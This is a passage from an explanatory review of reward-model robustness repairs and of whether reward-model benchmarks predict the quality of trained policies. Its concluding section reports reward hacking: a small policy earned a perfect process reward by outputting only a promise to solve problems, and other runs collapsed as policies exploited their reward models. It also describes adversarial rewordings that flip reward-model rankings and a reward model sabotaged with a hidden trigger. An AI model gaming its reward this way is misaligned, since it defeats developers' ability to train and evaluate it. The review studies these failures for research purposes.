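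Even within this method, the best kind of neutral pair depended on the benchmark. Attaching answers to unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench, which uses ordinary inputs. Having a language model rewrite the worse answer to match the better one's content gave the best result on reWordBench, which uses altered inputs.

In best-of-N selection on RewardBench's prompts, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to the standard model's in 28% of cases with four answers and 45% with 32, while the standard model's share rose from 14% to 22%. Crome's lead widened because there were fewer ties; it won about two-thirds of the remaining comparisons at every sample size. The developers instead attribute the wider lead to Crome's robustness to rare misleading features, which appear more often in large samples.

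Results were less encouraging on a test with harmful requests. When the reward models chose between two answers, about 32% to 33% of the requests got a harmful answer. When they chose among 32, the figure rose to 42.1% with standard training and 39.4% with Crome.

### Correcting the features inside a trained model

Retraining is expensive, so developers may want to repair an existing model instead. In May 2026, researchers at ETH Zürich tested a way to do this in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*. They took pairs that a reward model had ranked correctly and altered them until the order reversed, either with paraphrases aimed at that model's weak points or by adding misleading remarks about the answers' quality. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the paraphrases reversed 41% of the correctly ranked harmlessness pairs, and the remarks reversed 36%. The researchers searched deliberately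 for changes that would reverse the order, so these rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary rewording would do the same.

The repair uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that translates the activity in one layer of the reward model into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any given text. The list here has 16,384 features. The corrected score is

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x,y)$$

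where $c$ is a weighted sum of the features. Training chooses weights that restore the right order in the altered pairs, and penalises any correction to the originals. The reward model itself stays the same.

The table shows the results for the Skywork model, with a different correction in each row. Without a correction, the first two figures must be 0% and 100%, because the study kept only pairs that had changed from right to wrong.

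| Correction trained on | Reversed pairs put right | Original pairs still right | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 100 | 87.0 |
| Paraphrases, harmlessness | 20.5 | 93.8 | 87.1 |
| Remarks, harmlessness | 81.3 | 96.1 | 86.4 |
| Paraphrases, truthfulness | 51.7 | 100 | 87.5 |
| Remarks, truthfulness | 92.3 | 98.7 | 87.5 |

The score of 87.0 is higher than the 84.1 that Malik and colleagues list for this model, mainly because the study weights the six domains of RewardBench 2 by number of items instead of weighting them equally.

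The correction worked well against added remarks but poorly against paraphrases. On the 176 harmlessness pairs held out for testing, it fixed the ranking of 36 paraphrased pairs but introduced errors on 11 of the original pairs. The truthfulness results look better, but they come from an unusual set of pairs, of which the Skywork model ranked only 28.4% correctly before the correction, far below chance. Some of those pairs may be mislabelled, because the study labelled answers as false when their text differed too much from a reference answer.

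On RewardBench 2, the correction lowered scores by at most 0.6 points and raised them by at most 0.5. Adding it to a working model therefore did little harm, but repairing these reversals did not noticeably improve accuracy on new material. The exception was Beaver-7B, a much weaker model, which gained up to 8 points from a starting score of 27.8%.

A cruder version, which suppresses the 200 features that the alterations activate most, hurt performance much more. With features chosen from paraphrased harmlessness pairs, it lowered the RewardBench 2 score of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B from 83.0% to 59.6%.

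The correction also worked on new examples of the same kind of change. It corrected 68.7% of the reversed harmlessness pairs when the remarks used a different style and vocabulary, and 17.8% when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o. A separate classifier that used the same features to detect altered pairs transferred less well. Its accuracy on paraphrases fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when Claude wrote them, so it had probably learned something about GPT-4o's style. The researchers found all their alterations by searching against the uncorrected model, and a new search against the corrected model might find more.

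One control experiment bears on whether these weaknesses share a cause. In a reward model that other researchers had sabotaged with a hidden trigger, suppressing the 200 selected features corrected 95.1% of the triggered reversals, compared with 14.1% for 200 random features. For reversals caused by paraphrasing, the figures were 35.4% and 34.8%. The trigger works through a few identifiable features, whereas sensitivity to paraphrase seems to be spread across many, which the researchers suspect are entangled with features that carry meaning.

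### Reweighting the training data

*Patterning in Practice*, from September 2026, targets a different weakness, the preference for long and formatted answers that RM-Bench measures. It trains a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 Skywork preference pairs, identifies which pairs encourage the bias, and trains again with a different weight on each pair.

To estimate a pair's influence, the researchers sampled many slightly different versions of the trained model. If the versions with a lower loss on that pair also tend to have a lower loss on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, then giving the pair more weight should help with those comparisons. The estimates form a matrix $\hat\chi$ with one row for each difficulty level and one column for each training pair. The weight of pair $j$ is

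$$\rho_j = 1+\kappa\,\big(\hat\chi^{+}d\mu\big)_j$$

where $d\mu$ is the desired change in the losses, $\kappa$ the strength of the intervention, and $\hat\chi^{+}$ the pseudo-inverse of $\hat\chi$, which finds the smallest change in weights that should bring $d\mu$ about. The researchers asked for a higher loss on easy comparisons and a lower loss on hard ones, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. About 5% of the pairs received a negative weight, and for these they swapped the chosen and rejected answers. A second version set separate targets for five kinds of prompt, making 15 in all.

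| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the gap between easy and hard accuracy fell from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on normal comparisons fell slightly, so the model had become less biased but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hard accuracy rose unevenly even within RM-Bench, by 36.0 points in chat, 13.7 in mathematics and 0.3 in code.

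The worst side effect was on harmless prompts with alarming words, where a refusal is the wrong answer. Accuracy on easy comparisons of these prompts fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Training on these pairs teaches a model when not to refuse, but it also teaches the model to favor longer answers. The method had therefore cut the pairs' average weight to 0.27 and swapped the labels in 27% of them, which taught the model to prefer the refusal. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the drop in accuracy shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the overall gain on hard comparisons stayed the same.

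Setting fifteen targets avoided this collapse but lowered the model's RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. The more closely the weights fitted RM-Bench's structure, the worse the model did on RewardBench 2, which was not used to compute the weights. RewardBench 2 was not fully independent, though, because the researchers consulted it when choosing their targets.

RM-Bench also served as both target and test, which probably inflates the result. *SteerRM* (2026), which suppresses sparse features associated with Markdown in an already trained reward model, suggests how large this effect can be. *Patterning in Practice* reports that the method raised Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's hard accuracy by 9.2 points when the features were identified from separate examples, and by 13.2 points when they were identified from RM-Bench examples.

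The weights carried over to other models in the same family without new estimates. The original estimates had taken about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. The reused weights raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Gains on one test, losses on another

| Repair | Trained on | Tested on | Where it lost accuracy |
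|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase penalty | HelpSteer2 answers and their paraphrases | RewardBench, reWordBench | Original items in all four categories (2 to 6 points); altered Safety items (2 points) |
| Crome | UltraFeedback, plus causal and neutral pairs | UltraFeedback, RewardBench, reWordBench, best-of-N selection | UltraFeedback (under 1 point); RewardBench Chat (1 point, scoring version) |
| Feature correction (Skywork Llama model) | Pairs that an alteration had reversed | New pairs with similar alterations, RewardBench 2 | Up to 6% of the original pairs; RewardBench 2 (at most 0.6 points) |
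| Reweighting, three targets | Skywork pairs, weighted by their effect on RM-Bench | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 | Easy comparisons (14 points); RewardBench 2 (1.4 points) |
| Reweighting, fifteen targets | The same | The same | Easy comparisons (6 points); RewardBench 2 (4.3 points) |

None of these studies used both reWordBench and RM-Bench, so none trained a model against rewording and then measured its style bias, or the reverse, which would be the most direct test of a common cause. The closest evidence is that the paraphrase penalty also helped with changes unlike paraphrases. By contrast, Themis-RM was trained on five criteria of good code but was no harder to mislead than a specialist of the same size.

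Methods that correct one specific bias have the same trade-off. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that two existing corrections for length often raised accuracy on RewardBench pairs that do not fit the length bias and lowered it on pairs that do. The paper's own method, which adjusts individual neurons, largely avoided this trade-off for length, but for a bias concerning paragraphs it lowered accuracy on the pairs it was meant to help.

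A correction for length bias can also appear to work by one measure but fail by another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examined a published method that estimates how reward rises with length across many prompts and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the method cut the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the correlation became stronger in three of four leading reward models, now favouring shorter answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the same-prompt correlation became stronger in all four models, favouring longer answers.

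## Whether benchmark scores predict results in use

A developer who repairs a reward model, or picks one from a leaderboard, assumes that a better benchmark score will mean a better policy. Testing this takes a lot of compute, because a separate policy must be trained with each reward model before the policies can be compared. The few studies that have done so report fairly consistent results for best-of-N selection and much less consistent results for reinforcement learning.

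### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) as a cheap stand-in for this test. The human-preference part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The correctness part contains 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 answers, which an automatic check has marked right or wrong. All 32 come from the same language model, so a reward model can't score well just by favouring answers from a stronger model.

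To test which benchmark scores predict results in use, Frick and colleagues used each of nine leading reward models to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer that the reward model scored highest became the chosen one, and a randomly picked answer became the rejected one. Each copy then learned from these pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the trained copies.

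| Reward model used in training | Policy's Arena score | Accuracy on PPE's correctness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 69 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 62 |
| InternLM2-7B-reward | 1204 | 60 |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 64 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 61 |
| *None (starting policy)* | 1178 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 61 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56 |
| InternLM2-20B-reward | 1173 | 63 |
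| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 1172 | 61 |

The differences are small. The best trained policy leads the worst by 44 points, which corresponds to winning about 56% of votes, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that people liked no better than the starting one.

Accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena scores best, with a correlation of 0.77. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation was about 0.60 for accuracy on the correctness pairs, or 0.75 for the mathematics pairs alone. How well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots overall was almost unrelated to the Arena scores. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them, but Frick and colleagues had chosen models that did well on RewardBench, and within such a narrow range the order can easily reverse by chance.

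The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its scores on the kinds of prompt it handled worst, instead of by its average score. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. The pattern appeared with nearly every measure they tried, but they used the same nine models each time.

PPE's human votes had an advantage as a predictor because the votes, most of the training prompts and the final judges all came from Chatbot Arena. Four of the PPE researchers had also helped build the Athene models, which ranked first and second. Blind voting protects the ranking from bias, but the correlations depend heavily on these two models. Without them, the correlation for correctness accuracy falls from about 0.6 to 0.3.

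### Equal accuracy, unequal results

Collecting votes is slow, so most other studies treat one reward model as the truth and measure how well others can replace it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, 2024; ICLR 2025) trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on data that differed only in the share of preference labels they had flipped at random. They used each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as substitutes, which gave 90 combinations.

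The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ is the share of the possible true reward that it misses:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's average true reward, and $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest averages that any policy could reach within the same divergence from the starting policy. Nobody can compute these extremes for a language model, so Wen and colleagues estimated regret through the *normalised drop ratio*:

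$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi^*$ the result of optimising for the true reward with the same settings. Suppose that the average true reward starts at 2, and that optimisation raises it to 5 with the true reward but only to 3.5 with a substitute. The ratio is then 0.5. A higher ratio means lower regret.

Two equally accurate reward models can differ greatly on this measure. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Model A swaps only the two worst answers in its ranking, and model B swaps only the two best. Both rank five of the six pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 83%. Best-of-four selection returns the answer of quality 4 with model A and quality 3 with model B. A random choice would average 2.5, so selection gains the full 1.5 possible with model A but only a third of that with model B.

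In the experiment, the rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Reward models with accuracy in the same range still led to quite different regret.

Some loss is unavoidable with any imperfect reward model. Suppose that its score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow a bell curve. Each extra point of score then brings, on average,

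$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

points of true quality, where $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the quality and the noise. Accuracy $a$ depends on the same two numbers. Wen and colleagues calculated the relation numerically, but it simplifies to

$$d = \cos^2(180^\circ \times a)$$

An accuracy of 75% gives $d = 0.50$, and 90% gives 0.90. If all errors were independent noise, accuracy would therefore determine how much a policy gains, but the results included clear outliers. True reward hardly fell as best-of-N selection became stronger when the ground truth was the model trained without flipped labels, whereas it eventually fell with nearly every proxy reward model when the ground truth was the model trained with 15% of labels flipped.

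The similarity between the benchmark's prompts and the policy's also affected how well accuracy predicted results. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, but at only 0.15 with PPO results. Wen and colleagues suspect that different kinds of prompts influence each other during PPO. Paraphrasing the benchmark's prompts barely changed the correlation for best-of-N but steadily weakened it for PPO. Testing with five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlations by only 0.02 to 0.03, which is within the margin of error.

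Random label flips mostly add noise, whereas many real reward models share systematic preferences, such as a preference for longer answers. A flaw shared by the "true" model and its substitute would not show up as regret. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had already warned that results from such synthetic settings might not transfer, because reward models correlate with one another.

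### RewardBench 2 in selection and in training

Malik and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring policies on ordinary tests. In their best-of-N experiment, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt.

Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result of the responses the models picked. Factuality was the most predictive domain, and mathematics scores were especially useful for predicting results on mathematics and coding tests. These findings fit the close relation Kim and colleagues found between RewardMATH scores and best-of-N results. But the 113 models range from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain, so the correlation is less useful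 to a developer choosing between two leading models that differ by a point.

The reinforcement-learning experiment had a different outcome. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same initial policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests, with each of 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good policies. These policies came close to the 60.3 average of a comparable model trained with DPO, and the best one exceeded it.

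Results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy were mismatched. In some runs, the reward model was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while the policy was a Tulu model. In others, the reward model was trained only on Skywork's preference pairs, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO training. Some of these reward models had the highest benchmark scores of the 17, yet the policy often did not improve on its starting results.

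Malik and colleagues call the more harmful mismatch one of "lineage", but it was narrower than a difference between model families. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT share a base model and differ only in their later training. The experiment included only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy, which excluded most other families. In PPE's experiment, InternLM2-7B, which is not in the Llama family, produced the third-best policy, so a mismatch may do less harm in DPO than in PPO.

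The plateau may also look flatter than it was because Malik and colleagues report, for each reward model, the best checkpoint from several training settings. If a policy improved and then got worse as it learned to exploit the reward model, the reported result would come from the earlier, better checkpoint. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own policy, rather than downloading the finished model.

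### The spread of the scores

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, as did PPE's version of DPO, which turned each ranking into training pairs. PPO and similar algorithms make an answer more likely if its reward is above the policy's current average, and the further above it is, the stronger the effect.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of three answers. Reward model A scores them 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10, and reward model B scores them 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48. Both put the same answer first, so they are equally good for picking the best of the three. But that answer scores 0.40 above the average with model A and 0.02 above it with model B, so training with model A pushes the policy towards it twenty times as strongly.

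Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this spread as the variance of the rewards over the answers that a policy would write:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

They proved that raising the true reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance averaged over the training prompts at the start of training. In the example, the variance is 400 times as large with model A as with model B, so the minimum training time is about seven times as long with model B ($400^{1/3} \approx 7.4$).

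Multiplying model B's scores by 20 would solve the problem in this example, and developers often rescale rewards. However, rescaling does not help a reward model that separates excellent answers from terrible ones but gives almost the same score to everything the current policy writes. The spread of scores therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model. For best-of-N selection, by contrast, Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

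The researchers tested the theory with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy and ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. The table shows three of the five mixtures on a common scale.

| Reward model | Variance of rewards | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
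|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Half and half | 0.56 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.31 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True order, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100 | 100 |
| *True reward* | 0.26 | 100 | 100 |

Training with the squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first two passes through the data, training with one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training with the true reward. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on other answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

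The negative correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the team built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, and they do not mean that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, policies that learned from the imperfect models stopped improving sooner, and some got worse. In another test, which used public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and the scores it assigned rose the most during training, but true reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

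That test also showed that different policies did best with different reward models. A lack of spread could explain why mismatched reward models failed in RewardBench 2's experiment, but Malik and colleagues did not measure it. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) had reported that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones, but it also used other reward models to judge the policies.

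*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in a recent training run, in which Beam, an open language model, was trained with a generative reward model. When the reward model scored answers one at a time, the scores for answers to the same prompt filled only about a quarter of the available range. Using the probabilities behind its verdicts caused the opposite problem, because trivial differences earned nearly the maximum reward. Plain verdicts from comparisons with a reference answer worked best. Even so, training with the first version of the recipe peaked early and then collapsed as the policy learned to exploit the reward model. The developers also had to subtract a penalty for length.

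### Which errors do harm

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that in reinforcement learning some of these errors are harmless and a few help. If the policy's average reward is 2.0 and a reward model scores the better answer 1.0 and the worse one 1.5, the order is wrong, but both answers score below average, so training will usually make both less likely.

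A reward error can help training when the model is much more likely to give a mediocre answer than the best one. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. Training on these rewards first moved nearly all the probability to the mediocre answer, and then progress stalled. When the mediocre answer wrongly received −1, training moved the probability directly to the best answer.

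Shang and colleagues therefore propose a *harm-aware accuracy*, which counts an item as correct if every rejected answer scores below either the chosen answer or the policy's average $\bar V$:

$$\max_k r(x, y_k^-) < \max\{\, r(x, y^+),\ \bar V(x) \,\}$$

One study trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and treated ArmoRM's scores as the ground truth. The study's new accuracy measure usually predicted the policies' gains better than ordinary accuracy did. But no version of accuracy reached a correlation of 0.4 with those gains, and some correlations were negative. Results were similar with accuracy measured on RewardBench 2.

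### Looking behind the verdict

Generative reward models explain their verdicts, and a correct verdict can have a bad explanation. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model, with RRM-32B, a specialised judge. Their accuracy was almost the same on three benchmarks. On the pairwise form of RewardBench 2, for example, Qwen3-14B scored 87.9% and RRM-32B scored 88.5%. When each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy, rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, code, instruction following and general tasks, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

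Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each benchmark pair and checked whether the judges' explanations matched it. On RewardBench 2, the explanations didn't match for 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 36.7% of RRM-32B's. The two judges score about the same on verdicts alone, but when only verdicts with a matching explanation count, Qwen3-14B scores 70.2% and RRM-32B scores 56.0%.

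This comparison involves only two judges, and Qwen3-14B might have benefited from belonging to the same model family as the policy. Lai and colleagues also trained judges to match the reference explanations, and report that policies trained with those judges improved more. This is better evidence because the experiment deliberately changes the judges' reasoning instead of comparing two unrelated models.

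*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal representations of discriminative reward models, which give no explanation for their scores. Its benchmark, MRMBench, leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a simple classifier on the representation from which the model calculates its score. The classifier is trained to predict how harmless, helpful, correct, coherent, complex or wordy an answer is. If its predictions are accurate, the representation contains that information.

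Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models from two Llama models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs, then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. On all six qualities, the classifier's accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the policy's win rate against its starting version.

These correlations are high for reinforcement learning, but the ten models differ only in starting model and amount of data. Any measure that improves with more data would probably correlate highly in such a comparison. A representation can also contain information that the score does not use, so a model may detect wordiness very accurately and still reward it.

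A second experiment suggests that the internal representations are useful in training. Huo and colleagues discarded answers whose representations were far from all the familiar patterns, assuming that the rewards for those answers were unreliable. This raised the policy's win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%, while discarding the same number of answers at random lowered it to 54.3%.

### How many models the correlations rest on

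A benchmark for one domain might predict results there better than a general benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* reports that it does so for personal preferences, with both best-of-N selection and PPO. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark of counselling conversations, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results in counselling, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The published p-values imply that the comparison used only nine reward models, so a slight change in their order could remove the difference. The study judged replies by their similarity to a counsellor's actual reply, so a good but different reply would score poorly.

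Most of the other correlations also come from few reward models and a single policy.

| Experiment | Reward models | Policies | Use | Measure of the policy | Correlation with benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | 9 | 1 | DPO | People's votes | 0.77 |
| Flipped labels | 10 | 1 | Best-of-N | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Flipped labels | 10 | 1 | PPO | Another reward model | 0.61 |
| RewardBench 2 | 113 | 1 | Best-of-16 | Seven tests | 0.87 |
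| Spread of rewards | 6 | 1 | Reinforcement learning | Another reward model | −0.51 to −0.28 |
| MRMBench | 10 | 1 | PPO | Win rate | Above 0.8 |
| Harm-aware accuracy | 13 | 4 | Reinforcement learning | Another reward model | Below 0.4 |
| Counselling | 9 | 4 | Best-of-N | Similarity to a real reply | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.77 across nine independent reward models has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. For RewardBench 2's correlation of 0.87 across 113 models, the interval is about 0.82 to 0.91, but the true uncertainty is larger because many of those models share base models or training data. *Reward Auditor* found a strong correlation between lost confidence and training results, but also across only ten reward models.

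Only PPE's experiment measured which policy people preferred. Apart from the Beam run, the training experiments also used small policies, with at most 8 billion parameters, and a stronger policy might exploit reward-model flaws that these did not. Even a small policy can exploit a severe flaw. Tiwari and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model earned a perfect process reward by outputting only a promise to solve each problem.
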